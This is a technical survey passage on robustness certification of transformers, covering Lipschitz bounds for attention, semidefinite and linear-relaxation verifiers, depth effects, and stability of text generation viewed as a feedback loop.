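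The growth stops once there are enough tokens. Let a = ‖A‖R². All logits lie between −a and a, so no weight exceeds e²ᵃ/n and no token receives more than e²ᵃ of attention in total. The √n in the upper bound can therefore be replaced by eᵃ when eᵃ is smaller. Castin and colleagues study this regime by treating the tokens as a probability distribution, and obtain the bound ‖V‖(1 + 3a)e²ᵃ for every n. Their worst inputs have one token on one side and all the others on the opposite side. The regime is irrelevant in practice, since for a = 96, eᵃ falls below √n only beyond 10⁸³ tokens.

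### Growth on real text

Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants on typical inputs, using passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they ran ten passages through a model up to a chosen attention layer. The Jacobian for 100 tokens has 76,800 rows, so they estimated its norm by power iteration, which only requires multiplying vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose.

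On real text, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in an untrained GPT-2 and in two versions of BERT, one with a causal mask. On two-cluster inputs it grew like √n, though for the untrained GPT-2 this required token vectors of norm 100, compared with 27.7 on real text.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than √n. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, because the norms of GPT-2's normalized tokens varied with the length of the text. Castin and colleagues attribute this variation to the learned position vectors.

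Going from 100 to 100,000 tokens would multiply the constant by 5.6 at the rate n^(1/4) and by 32 at the rate √n. Without measurements beyond 100 tokens, it is hard to say which rate is closer for current context lengths. Castin and colleagues see the growth as an obstacle to robust transformers unless designers change the architecture or fix the input length. They consider dividing the layer's output by its √n bound promising for vision transformers, which have a fixed input length.

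### What quadratic constraints can express

The squared Euclidean norm is a quadratic form, but the squared largest-token norm is a maximum of n quadratic forms, so a single quadratic constraint cannot express it. A certificate that bounds the Euclidean gain of attention therefore includes the factor √n.

The factor of √n can enter once instead of at every layer. Emadi points out that converting a bound between the two norms multiplies it by at most √n. With 1,024 tokens, √n is 32, and converting at each of twelve attention layers would multiply the overall bound by about 10¹⁸. Multiplying the layers' largest-token bounds together and then converting the product introduces only one factor of 32. Newhouse and colleagues state their bounds in the largest-token norm, so their 10²⁶⁴ includes no factor from context length.

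A semidefinite program can also imitate the largest-token norm. It can give each token its own constraint ‖Δxⱼ‖² ≤ δ², with its own multiplier, and bound one output at a time. But suppose that it describes output i by a single inequality with fixed coefficients,

‖Δyᵢ‖² ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ‖Δxⱼ‖².

When V = I and token j receives nearly all of token i's attention somewhere in the region, moving token j alone shows that wⱼ must be at least about 1. If this can happen for each of the n tokens, the coefficients sum to about n or more. When every token moves by δ, the inequality's bound on the change in even a single output is then about √n · δ or more.

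The factor returns because a single inequality has to cover every possible target of attention, even though the attention weights always sum to one. Keeping the weights as variables and constraining them to sum to one can avoid this loss of tightness, but it makes the optimization program much larger.

### The size of the certificate

A block has nd token coordinates, while each head has n² logits and as many weights. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, 12 heads and its full context of 1,024 tokens, the counts are:

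| Variables in one block | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Token coordinates | nd | 786,432 |
| Hidden units of the feed-forward layer | 4nd | 3,145,728 |
| Logits without a mask | 12n² | 12,582,912 |
| Logits with a causal mask | 12n(n + 1)/2 | 6,297,600 |

Doubling the context doubles the number of token coordinates and hidden units but roughly quadruples the number of logits. Logits outnumber token coordinates beyond 64 tokens without a mask and beyond 127 tokens with a causal mask.

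Cocoercivity of softmax needs only one multiplier per row of logits, or 12,288 for the block, but the matrix in the semidefinite program has a row for every variable. For the block's logits alone, under the causal mask, a dense matrix has 4 × 10¹³ entries and takes about 320 terabytes in double precision. The attention weights and the other eleven blocks would add to this. Solvers can save memory where the matrix is mostly zeros, and one can split the problem by head or by token, but splitting discards relations between the pieces.

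Ataei's median running time for a single head grew roughly as the cube of the number of tokens between five and thirteen tokens. At that rate, 1,024 tokens would take around six years. Two measurements are weak evidence for such an extrapolation, but the estimate is too long for faster hardware alone to make practical.

### Masks, windows and sparse attention

Under a causal mask, token j is visible only to itself and the n − j tokens after it, so it receives at most n − j + 1 in total attention. Changing the last token affects only one output, but changing the first can still affect all n, so the worst case remains √n. Castin and colleagues prove the same upper bound as without a mask. The favoured token is sometimes a fixed marker at the start of every prompt. With a causal mask, that marker's vector at each layer is the same for every prompt, so a certificate can treat it as a constant.

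Castin and colleagues claim that their bound for very many tokens, ‖V‖(1 + 3a)e²ᵃ, also holds for masked attention. It fails for two tokens with A = 0 and V = 1. The bound is then 1, but moving the first token by δ moves the outputs by δ and δ/2, a Euclidean change of about 1.118δ. Their proof compares the two inputs only at the current position, but a masked output also depends on all earlier positions. A larger bound, ‖V‖(a + 2(1 + 2a)e²ᵃ), does hold and is independent of n. It follows from two facts: each weight in row i is at most e²ᵃ/i, and replacing each number in a sequence by the average of the numbers up to it at most doubles the Euclidean norm, by Hardy's inequality.

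Sliding windows change more. In the version that Raschka, in *sliding window attention*, describes, a token attends to itself and the W − 1 tokens before it. Each token is then visible to at most W others, counting itself, and √n becomes √W. Raschka, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, gives the example of a 4,096-token window in a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Attention pattern | Euclidean factor per layer | Logits per head |
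|---|---|---|
| Full | 506 | 65.5 billion |
| Causal | 506 | 32.8 billion |
| Causal with a window of 4,096 | 64 | 1.04 billion |

Stacking window layers lets each token affect more positions. After twelve layers, one token can affect 49,141 positions, so converting a largest-token bound for the whole stack multiplies it by about 222. Most such models also keep some global layers. Raschka gives a ratio of five window layers to one global layer for Gemma 3, while Arcee's Trinity and OLMo 3 both have a ratio of three to one. A single global layer lets a token affect every later position again, so the factor for the whole model returns to √n.

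The largest-token bound holds under any fixed mask, because each output is a weighted average of the tokens the mask allows. For the same reason, a narrower window doesn't tighten the bound.

Some sparse designs instead let each query attend only to the k tokens with the highest logits. This selection makes the layer discontinuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant in any norm. When two tokens a and b change places at the cut-off, their logits are equal, and the output jumps by p(xₐ − x_b)V, where p is the weight of the token at the cut-off. But p is the smallest of k weights, so it is at most 1/k, and the jump is at most 2R‖V‖/k. For k = 2,048, this bound is about 0.1% of R‖V‖, and a certificate could include it as a fixed error for each swap. The certificate would still require bounds on the logits of all visible tokens to determine which ones the layer can select.

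## Semidefinite and local bounds for a transformer block

A semidefinite program can combine separate constraints for each step of an attention head and search for the best multipliers. For two tokens, we can solve it by hand, and the resulting bound is worse than the general one.

### Assembling the matrix inequality

Take output i of one head, with every token at most R long. Stack the changes of all tokens into one column Δx, and let Δz and Δp be the changes in token i's logits and weights. Bars mark averages over the two inputs. Four constraints lead from Δx to the output:

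- Query-key product: logit j changes by ΔxᵢAx̄ⱼᵀ + x̄ᵢAΔxⱼᵀ, so ‖Δz‖² ≤ ΔxᵀPΔx, where ΔxᵀPΔx stands for 2R²‖A‖²(n‖Δxᵢ‖² + ‖Δx‖²).
- Softmax: ΔpᵀΔz ≥ 2‖Δp‖², by cocoercivity.
- Moving values under fixed weights: g = Σⱼ p̄ⱼΔxⱼV satisfies ‖g‖² ≤ ‖V‖²‖Δx‖².
- Changing weights on fixed values: h = Σⱼ Δpⱼx̄ⱼV satisfies ‖h‖² ≤ c²‖Δp‖², with c = √n · R‖V‖.

The head's output changes by g + h. The residual connection adds the token's own change, which we can write as EΔx for a matrix E that picks out token i. (Without the residual, E = 0.) The goal is

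‖EΔx + g + h‖² ≤ ΔxᵀWΔx,

where W is a diagonal matrix that gives token j the coefficient ρⱼ. If no token moves by more than δ, the output then moves by at most √(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ) · δ. With multipliers t₁ to t₄ for the four constraints, the certificate is the matrix inequality

```
        Δx                       Δz      Δp             g            h
[ W − EᵀE − t₁P − t₃‖V‖²I       0        0             −Eᵀ          −Eᵀ       ]
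[ 0                             t₁I     −t₂I            0            0        ]
[ 0                            −t₂I     (4t₂ − t₄c²)I   0            0        ]  ⪰  0
[ −E                            0        0             (t₃ − 1)I    −I        ]
[ −E                            0        0             −I           (t₄ − 1)I ]
```

where ⪰ 0 means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. A solver minimizes the sum of the ρⱼ.

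The program represents the residual connection exactly, because it is linear. The other steps all loosen the bound. The constraint on the query-key product replaces A by its norm, so it allows every logit to change as fast as the steepest one. The softmax constraint allows a slope of 1/2 at every input. The constraint on g has to cover every possible set of weights. The constraint on h allows the worst possible alignment between the weight changes and the values.

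In long contexts, the losses at softmax and at h are by far the largest. If every token moves by δ, the constraints allow h to reach n‖A‖‖V‖R²δ, while the general bound for the largest-token norm limits the same term to 2‖A‖‖V‖R²δ. For 1,024 tokens, the first limit is 512 times the second. The general bound avoids this gap by measuring weight changes in the ℓ₁ norm, which a few quadratic constraints can't express. A larger program could keep A and V as matrices and use a multiplier for each logit, but it would have the size problems described earlier.

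### The semidefinite bound for two tokens

Let both tokens be numbers between −1 and 1, with A = V = 1 and no residual connection. Write e = x₁ − x₂ for the gap between them. The first token's two logits differ by x₁e, its weight on itself is p = 1/(1 + exp(−x₁e)), and its output is

y₁ = x₂ + pe.

At (1, −1), p is 0.88. The output y₁ has slope 1.51 with respect to x₁ and −0.09 with respect to x₂, so if each token moves by a small δ, y₁ can move by 1.60δ. The maximum of this factor over the square is about 1.61, near (0.94, −1). The general bound 1 + 2‖A‖R² is 3.

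With only two tokens, we can use sharper constraints than in the general matrix. Write a and b for the changes in x₁ and x₂, and w for the change in p. The logit difference x₁e changes by r + s, where r = x̄₁(a − b) and s = ēa. The product pe changes by g + h, where g = p̄(a − b) and h = ēw. The average x̄₁ is at most 1 in size, ē is at most 2, and p̄ lies between 0 and 1. This gives five constraints:

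| Step | Constraint | Best multiplier | Worst case it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, gap changes | r² ≤ (a − b)² | 0.905 | x̄₁ = 1 |
| Logits, query changes | s² ≤ 4a² | 0.809 | ē = 2 |
| Softmax | w(r + s − 4w) ≥ 0 | 3.416 | Slope 1/4 |
| Values, fixed weights | g(a − b − g) ≥ 0 | 3.618 | p̄ = 1 |
| Values, changing weights | h² ≤ 4w² | 1.708 | ē = 2 |

With these multipliers, the program proves Δy₁² ≤ 6.85a² + 3.62b². The semidefinite bound is therefore √10.47, or about 3.24 (exactly 1 + √5). This is slightly looser than the general bound, and both are about twice the true value.

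Most of the looseness in the bound comes from combining worst cases that never occur together. The values a = 1, b = −1, r = s = 2, w = 1 and g = h = 2 satisfy all five constraints and change the output by 3, so no choice of multipliers can give a bound below 3. These values combine a gap of 2 with a softmax slope of 1/4. But a gap of 2 is possible only at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), where the logits differ by 2 and the slope is 0.105. The program allows the impossible combination because it treats the gap inside the logits and the gap that multiplies w as unrelated numbers.

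The remaining 0.24 comes from using fixed coefficients for a² and b². The weight p̄ can favour either token, and the coefficients must cover both cases. With constant logits the true constant would be 1, but a program that constrains p̄ only to lie between 0 and 1 would give √2.

A smaller region reduces the first loss. For tokens within 0.1 of (1, −1), the logit difference lies between 1.62 and 2.42, so the softmax slope is at most 0.138. Putting such intervals into the formula for Δy₁ gives a bound of 2.17, and for tokens within 0.01 the bound is 1.65. One could cover the whole square with small regions and bound each separately, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

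### No published semidefinite bound for a full block

As of early December 2026, no published semidefinite program appears to bound the Lipschitz constant of a full transformer block or prove its stability. The closest is Ataei's relaxation, which bounds the worst-case output of a single attention head. He tested it on GPT-2 small. A program for a full block would also need constraints for normalization and the feed-forward layer, and it would have to apply the same token changes to every head.

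A related paper, *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025), puts a transformer inside an adaptive controller to combine self-attention with the stability guarantees of adaptive control. These guarantees cover the controlled system while the weights adapt, so they have little bearing on a language model with fixed weights. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) use semidefinite programming only indirectly. Their bound for attention itself is a formula, but they build the linear maps of their transformers from a type of layer that keeps the weight norms below a chosen limit. In earlier work, three of them had helped derive this type of layer from a semidefinite program.

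### Bounds around a known input

To certify a prediction, it is enough to compare the given input X with every nearby input X′. Havens and colleagues exploit this by splitting the change in a head's output into

P(X)(X′ − X)V + (P(X′) − P(X))X′V,

where P(X) is the matrix of attention weights. The first term is linear in X′ − X, with known coefficients, so they compute its largest possible size exactly. They include all heads and the residual connection in this calculation. If a token attends only to itself and V = −1/2, for example, the residual and the head together have slope 1/2, while adding their norms would give 3/2. For the second term they multiply three separate estimates, for softmax, for the logits and for X′V.

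At (1, −1), with no residual connection, the first term contributes 1 and the second contributes 4 for very small changes, so the bound is 5. The true slope is 1.60, which is the same here in the Euclidean norm. Part of the excess is avoidable because Havens and colleagues use the old Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax. Using 1/2 instead lowers the bound to 3.

Yudin and colleagues go further and use the softmax slope at the actual attention weights. Their formula gives 1 + 4 × 0.21 = 1.84 at (1, −1), quite close to the truth:

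| Bound for two tokens | Inputs covered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Havens and colleagues | (1, −1) compared with very close inputs | 5 |
| Semidefinite program | Any two inputs in the square | 3.24 |
| General largest-token bound | Any two inputs in the square | 3 |
| Interval estimate | Any two inputs within 0.1 of (1, −1) | 2.17 |
| Yudin and colleagues | Slope at (1, −1) | 1.84 |
| Exact slope | Slope at (1, −1) | 1.60 |

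The bound of Yudin and colleagues contains ‖X‖², which can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so for very long inputs it is looser than the √n bound of Castin and colleagues. On 5,000 ImageNet images at a realistic length of 196 tokens each, it was tighter than the earlier bounds in every head and layer of a large vision transformer. The bound for several heads together is the sum of their individual bounds.

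They also used the softmax slope as a training penalty. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the penalty raised a vision transformer's accuracy under one standard attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 88.8%. This is evidence that the slope affects robustness, but accuracy under one attack does not certify robustness to others, and the formula covers only a single input.

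Havens and colleagues' bound covers a neighbourhood, and they used it to certify image classifiers. To do so, they replaced layer normalization with a projection that shortens long tokens and leaves short ones unchanged, and they made the feed-forward layers 1-Lipschitz. On a three-layer model for CIFAR-10, they certified 29.1% of images at a radius of 0.02, in about 0.06 seconds per image. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN certified 41.2% but took 6.7 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.05, their bound certified 16.0% and the verifier 14.1%. These radii are small compared with the 36/255, or 0.14, usual for Lipschitz-bounded classifiers.

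### Verifiers based on linear relaxations

CROWN and related methods enclose each intermediate value between two linear functions of the values before it, then substitute backwards until the output lies between two linear functions of the input. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the input region under these bounds, the prediction is certified. Because the linear functions keep the signs of their coefficients, contributions that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound, unlike in a Lipschitz bound computed by multiplying norms.

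*Robustness Verification for Transformers* extended this to attention in 2020. It bounds each product in the logits between two planes taken from the McCormick inequalities, and splits softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. Tracking every dependence between tokens backwards would take a lot of computation, so the method computes the bounds for attention in a forward pass and uses backward substitution for the other layers.

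A 2021 method by Bonaert and colleagues uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Their version also allows coefficients with a joint limit on their norm. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that this method is much more efficient than the 2020 method but does not certify more. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* tightened the softmax step in 2023.

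Two recent methods tighten the bounds on the query-key products by using weighted averages of two planes. The McCormick inequalities give two planes for the lower bound on a product and two for the upper bound, and the 2020 method always uses the same one of each pair. Huang and colleagues show that both planes in a pair, and every weighted average of them, have the same average error over the rectangle, so they use gradient descent to choose the average that helps most with the property to be proved. BuFFeT, the method in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, writes the better of the two planes as a ReLU expression and relaxes that expression, which gives the same family of averages.

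Both groups tested classifiers that label short texts as positive or negative, and perturbed the vector of one token. With three layers, Huang and colleagues raised the average certified Euclidean radius from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp reviews and from 0.271 to 0.279 on film reviews. BuFFeT's gains were small with one layer and larger with more. In the most favourable case, on a six-layer model, its certified radius was 3.6 times that of the 2020 method. Its optimization took 974 seconds on average for six-layer models of film reviews, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. A faster variant, which chooses between the two planes by a fixed rule, took 13 seconds but had smaller gains. BuFFeT also handled TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. The six-layer models tested with BuFFeT use a normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so they avoid the steep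 slopes near the origin.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves the softmax step exactly. Given an interval for each logit, it finds the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of fixed numbers c₁, …, cₙ, one per token. Raising one logit always moves the average towards that token's number, so the minimum occurs with every logit at an end of its interval. The tokens with the smallest numbers take the upper ends and the rest take the lower ends, so after sorting the numbers, one only has to try n + 1 cut-off points instead of all 2ⁿ combinations.

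The improvement can be large. The share of images certified against pixel changes of up to 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8% on a one-layer model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On complete blocks with attention, a residual connection and a feed-forward layer, trained on pictures of clothing, certified accuracy for pixel changes of up to 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, while ordinary accuracy was 70.8%.

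No verifier that uses only the intervals of the logits and the numbers c₁, …, cₙ can improve on this softmax step. According to Rezazadeh and Davoodi, such a verifier still ignores relations between logits, relations between logits and values, and the fact that different rows may reach their worst cases at different inputs. The two-token example loses most of its accuracy in the same way, since a large gap between the tokens rules out a steep softmax. An exact softmax step is therefore not enough for long contexts. In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's tests on synthetic attention rows, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more.

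### Multiplying bounds over many layers

If each of N blocks has Lipschitz constant at most L, the whole stack has constant at most Lᴺ. If the bound for each block is too large by a factor of two, the product of the bounds over twelve blocks is too large by a factor of 4,096.

The product can be far too large even if the constant of every layer is exact. Apply the two-token head twelve times, starting from (1, −1). The outputs stay in the square, because each is a weighted average of the inputs, so the general bound applies at every step:

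| Twelve heads in a row | Value |
|---|---|
| General bound of 3 per head | 531,441 |
| Largest true slope of 1.61 per head | About 300 |
| Actual sensitivity at (1, −1) | 2.34 |

The head moves the tokens from (1, −1) to (0.76, −0.76), then to (0.40, −0.40) and (0.06, −0.06). By the fourth step they are so close together that attention is almost a plain average. The steep inputs occur only at the beginning, but the product assumes one at every layer. It also assumes that the direction one layer amplifies most is the worst direction for the next. Other starting points in the square may be more sensitive than (1, −1), so 2.34 is not a Lipschitz constant for the stack.

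Residual connections slow the tokens' collapse towards each other, but they add 1 to the bound of every sublayer. If each sublayer has Lipschitz constant ℓ, a stack of 24 has a bound of (1 + ℓ)²⁴. This is 9.8 for ℓ = 0.1 and about 17 million for ℓ = 1, so the bound is useful only if ℓ is small. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* proves that residual blocks weaken the accumulation of rounding errors over depth, but its analysis is first-order. It therefore applies only to very small errors, whereas a certificate has to cover changes of a stated size.

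Depth also hurts methods that follow a specific input through the network. Havens and colleagues pass the radius of possible changes from layer to layer, and each layer enlarges it. At an initial radius of 0.05, they certified 16.0% of images for a three-layer network, 11.9% for four layers and 8.3% for five. For the linear relaxations, the intervals widen with depth, which makes every product and softmax harder to bound. On Yelp reviews, the best method of Huang and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.32 for a one-layer network, 0.22 for two layers and 0.14 for three. These are separately trained models, so some of the decline may be a real loss of robustness.

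Castin and colleagues point out that for feed-forward networks, the exact constant of each linear map and activation function is known, and the hard part is combining the layers. In transformers, a single attention layer is also hard to bound. LipSDP handles several layers in one semidefinite program instead of multiplying their constants. For a transformer, that program would be enormous, and constraints on the separate steps could still miss the most important relation, as they do for two tokens.

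## Text generation as a feedback loop

When a language model writes text, every token it produces becomes part of its next input. This creates a feedback loop, so a small error can pass through all the model's layers again with each new token. Control theory has stability theorems for such loops, but ordinary text generation violates several of the theorems' assumptions.

### The loop and the stability theorem

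Let the state be the last K tokens. At each step the transformer maps the state to next-token logits z, a sampler turns z into a token, and that token enters the state while the oldest one drops out. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit. Random sampling at temperature τ picks token i with probability softmax(z/τ)ᵢ. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each entry of z/τ and picking the token with the largest sum gives the same distribution. Written this way, the sampler is a fixed rule and the noise is an external disturbance. Rounding errors are a second disturbance. The prompt sets the initial state, and later user messages or tool results are external inputs.

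The stability theorem of Megretski and Rantzer splits a loop into a stable linear system G and an operator Δ that contains everything else. Here G is the register that stores the last K tokens, and Δ is the transformer with its sampler. LTH's lecture slides *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017) list the conditions for the loop to be stable. Δ must be causal, so that its output never depends on later inputs. For every κ from 0 to 1, the loop with κΔ in place of Δ must be well posed, and κΔ must satisfy the integral quadratic constraint. G must satisfy a complementary inequality at every frequency. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, by Seiler, Packard and Balas, defines a stable loop as one with a single bound on its gain that holds over all finite horizons.

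The loop is causal because each token depends only on earlier ones. It is well-posed because the feedback is delayed by one step, so the current output can be computed without solving an equation for it.

The context grows until the window is full, so the state has a fixed dimension only from then on, unless one reserves all K places from the start and masks the empty ones. Every token stays in the register for K steps, so the register's Euclidean gain is √K, or 32 for GPT-2's 1,024 tokens. A small-gain proof in that norm would need the gain from the context to the next token to be below 1/32. If the context is measured instead by the norm of its largest token, the register's gain is 1.

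The theorem concerns signals that decay over time. Token vectors do not decay, so we apply the theorem to their deviation from a reference behaviour. This reference is harder to find because fluent text has no equilibrium that could serve as an operating point. The natural choice is a second run of the same loop with the same noise.

### What happens at a tie

Comparing two runs exposes the worst violation, which is that greedy choice is discontinuous. Suppose that in the reference run the top logit leads by at least m at every step, and let D be the largest distance between two token vectors. If every logit changes by less than m/2, the choice stays the same. If some logit changes by more, the token vector moves by at most D. In both cases

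‖change in token vector‖ ≤ (2D/m) · ‖Δz‖∞,

so the sampler does have a finite gain around this run. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, computed D = 1.21 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. A lead of 0.1 then gives a gain of 24, and an exact tie gives no finite gain at all.

Near-ties are common enough to matter. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and task. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 answers to school maths problems diverged. In 30 of these, the two leading logits at the measured step were exactly equal after rounding. In matched answers that did not diverge, the top logit's median lead over the second was 5.9.

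Even reordering the arithmetic can change the generated text. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having the large model check several drafted tokens in one pass. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), checking four tokens at a time changed 60% of 150 greedy outputs within 128 tokens, through rounding alone. The top token's lead over the second was 0.25 or less at 5.6% of positions on school maths and at 10.8% on a set of science questions.

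Picking a single token erases the rounding error as long as the leads are large enough. If rounding shifts every logit by less than half the lead, both runs feed back the same token, and no difference passes through the text to the next step. After one flip, however, the contexts differ by a whole token. More precise arithmetic postpones the flip. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs diverged between hardware configurations in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

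Greedy choice still satisfies the incremental constraint ⟨Δa, Δz⟩ ≥ 0 for any two logit vectors z, where a is a vector with a single 1 marking the chosen token. Softmax's cocoercivity reduces to this constraint as τ goes to zero. Like the similar constraint for x³, it does not limit the gain. Megretski and Rantzer handle operators without a finite gain by enclosing them in an inner feedback loop that has one. For greedy choice, such a loop could subtract a multiple of a from the logits within the same step. This makes the gain finite, but the sampler no longer always picks a single token. With logits of 2 and 1.9 and a multiple of 1, the only consistent solution is a mixture with weights 0.55 and 0.45.

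### A softmax loop with an exact threshold

If mixtures are acceptable, softmax is the obvious way to produce them. Consider the loop

p⁺ = softmax(Wp/τ),

where p holds the weights of n tokens and Wᵢⱼ says how much weight on token j raises the next logit of token i. Softmax has slope at most 1/2, so

‖Δp⁺‖ ≤ (‖W‖/(2τ)) · ‖Δp‖.

If τ > ‖W‖/2, every step brings any two runs closer by at least a fixed factor. The loop then has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from every starting point.

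For two tokens and W = 3I, each token favours its own repetition. The difference d = p₁ − p₂ follows

d⁺ = tanh(3d/(2τ)),

and the certificate requires τ > 1.5. At τ = 2, d shrinks by at least a quarter per step. At τ = 1, two new fixed points have appeared at d = ±0.86, and the slightest initial preference for one token grows until that token has 93% of the weight. Such fixed points exist for every τ below 1.5, so the condition is exact. The older softmax constant of 1 would have required τ > 3.

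In *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, Wang (2026) proves the general version, which allows a constant vector added to the logits and several softmax outputs that feed into one another. Wang also replaces ‖W‖ with ‖ΠWΠ‖, where Π subtracts the mean, which can make the condition on τ much less strict. For example, adding 10 to every entry of W = 3I raises all logits by the same amount, so the loop doesn't change. But ‖W‖ rises from 3 to 23, so the plain condition becomes τ > 11.5, while the projected condition remains τ > 1.5.

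For symmetric W, Wang proves that the fixed point is unique using only the largest eigenvalue of ΠWΠ, but uniqueness does not guarantee that the loop converges. With W = −3I, for example, each token makes its own repetition less likely. The fixed point is unique at every temperature, but at τ = 1 the loop alternates forever between d = 0.86 and d = −0.86. A certificate for generation therefore has to prove that the loop converges, as the norm condition does.

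### A real transformer in a smooth loop

Jones put pretrained language models into a loop of this kind. The input is a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x, which is the average of all token vectors weighted by the model's next-token probabilities from the previous step. The state thus has a fixed dimension (896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B), and the sampler is smooth.

If the transformer passed x straight through and the model used the same token vectors for input and output, the loop would be

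x⁺ = Eᵀ softmax(Ex/τ),

where the rows of E are the token vectors. The right side is the gradient of a convex function φ. Jones uses this to show that ½‖x‖² − φ(x) falls at each step by at least half the squared length of the step, which rules out cycles and chaos. The example with W = 3I has this form and the one with W = −3I does not. Once the transformer is back in the loop, the gradient structure is gone.

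What remains is a contraction bound. The loop contracts if

τ > D²L/4,

where L is the largest slope of the transformer from x to its final hidden state. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a small steering vector added inside the network, this threshold is at least 2,700. In long temperature sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only up to a temperature of about 1.9. (Chaos here means that tiny differences between runs grow on average and no repeating cycle appears.) A temperature of 2,700 is useless for writing text. If the logits span a range of 60, no token is then more than about 2% likelier than any other.

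The gap has the same cause as the loss from multiplying bounds over layers. Jones multiplied the norms of single-step Jacobians along recorded runs, and the bound allowed growth at every setting, whether the run was chaotic or periodic. Treating 16 steps as one block gave the correct sign in 22 of 24 sampled cases, compared with 13 for blocks of up to four steps. In one eight-step cycle, each step stretches some direction by a factor between 1.2 and 21, but the eight steps together shrink every direction.

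Jones proved that this cycle exists in the full stored model and attracts nearby states, using interval arithmetic to rigorously bound every rounding error. At another setting, Jones used the same method to prove that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle each attract nearby states, so no certificate of global convergence can exist there. The neighbourhoods that provably lead to these two cycles have radii of about 10⁻²⁰⁵ and 10⁻²¹¹. These results are remarkable as proofs about a complete transformer in a loop, but they cover almost none of the state space.

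Longer memory seems to make chaos more common. When Qwen2.5-7B received its last 8 or 16 mixtures instead of one, it was chaotic at more than four in five of the temperatures tested, up from one in three. Jones stresses that ordinary generation, which has discrete tokens and a growing context, differs from both setups.

### Distributions over contexts

Randomness becomes useful if the state is a probability distribution over contexts instead of a single context. One step of generation acts linearly on this distribution, so ties cause no jumps. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that with a full sliding window the distribution converges to the same limit whatever the prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the usual conditions for such a limit: every context can eventually lead to every other, and the process has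 no fixed period. Softmax sampling meets these conditions because it never gives a token zero probability. Greedy decoding, which does not meet them, must eventually enter a cycle because there are finitely many contexts, but different prompts may lead to different cycles.

After n tokens, the bound of Zekri and colleagues on the remaining distance from the limit is

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. With GPT-2's vocabulary and window, there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ contexts, so ε is at most 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁴. No text will ever be long enough for the bound to say anything. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, convergence took 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and 30 steps at 2, and at 0.2 it was incomplete after a million.

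Fast convergence would be a defect anyway, because once the distribution has reached its limit, the text no longer depends on the prompt.

### Steering the loop with prompts

Prompting works only because the loop retains its input. In control theory, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some choice of input can produce. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia passage. On Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded for the true next token in over 97% of cases, and for the model's 75 most likely tokens in at least 85%. Some short prompts turned the least likely token into the most likely one. The paper also proves an upper bound on what a single attention layer can reach, in terms of the singular values of its weight matrices.

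In *Taming AI Bots*, also from 2023, Soatto and colleagues defined the state by meaning instead of wording. Under assumptions about how well the model is trained, they showed that a prompt can lead the model to any meaning, though perhaps with small probability.

A successful search shows that an output is reachable, but a safety certificate requires proof that some outputs are unreachable. For long outputs, counting can prove this. With greedy decoding and GPT-2's vocabulary, ten free prompt tokens allow at most about 10⁴⁷ different continuations, while there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. But counting can't show that any particular harmful text is unreachable.

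### Transformers as controllers

Most of these obstacles don't arise when a transformer controls a machine, as in LyAT, the adaptive controller mentioned earlier. The machine has an equilibrium, the output is a continuous signal, and the designer fixes the number of past measurements.

If the weights are fixed instead, the finite gain of attention already proves something. Let a machine with state x follow x⁺ = αx + u, and let the controller apply u = v · (average of recent states), with attention choosing the weights of the average. The average is never larger than the largest state in the window, so

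|x⁺| ≤ (|α| + |v|) · (largest recent |x|).

If |α| + |v| < 1, the state tends to zero, however the attention weights behave.

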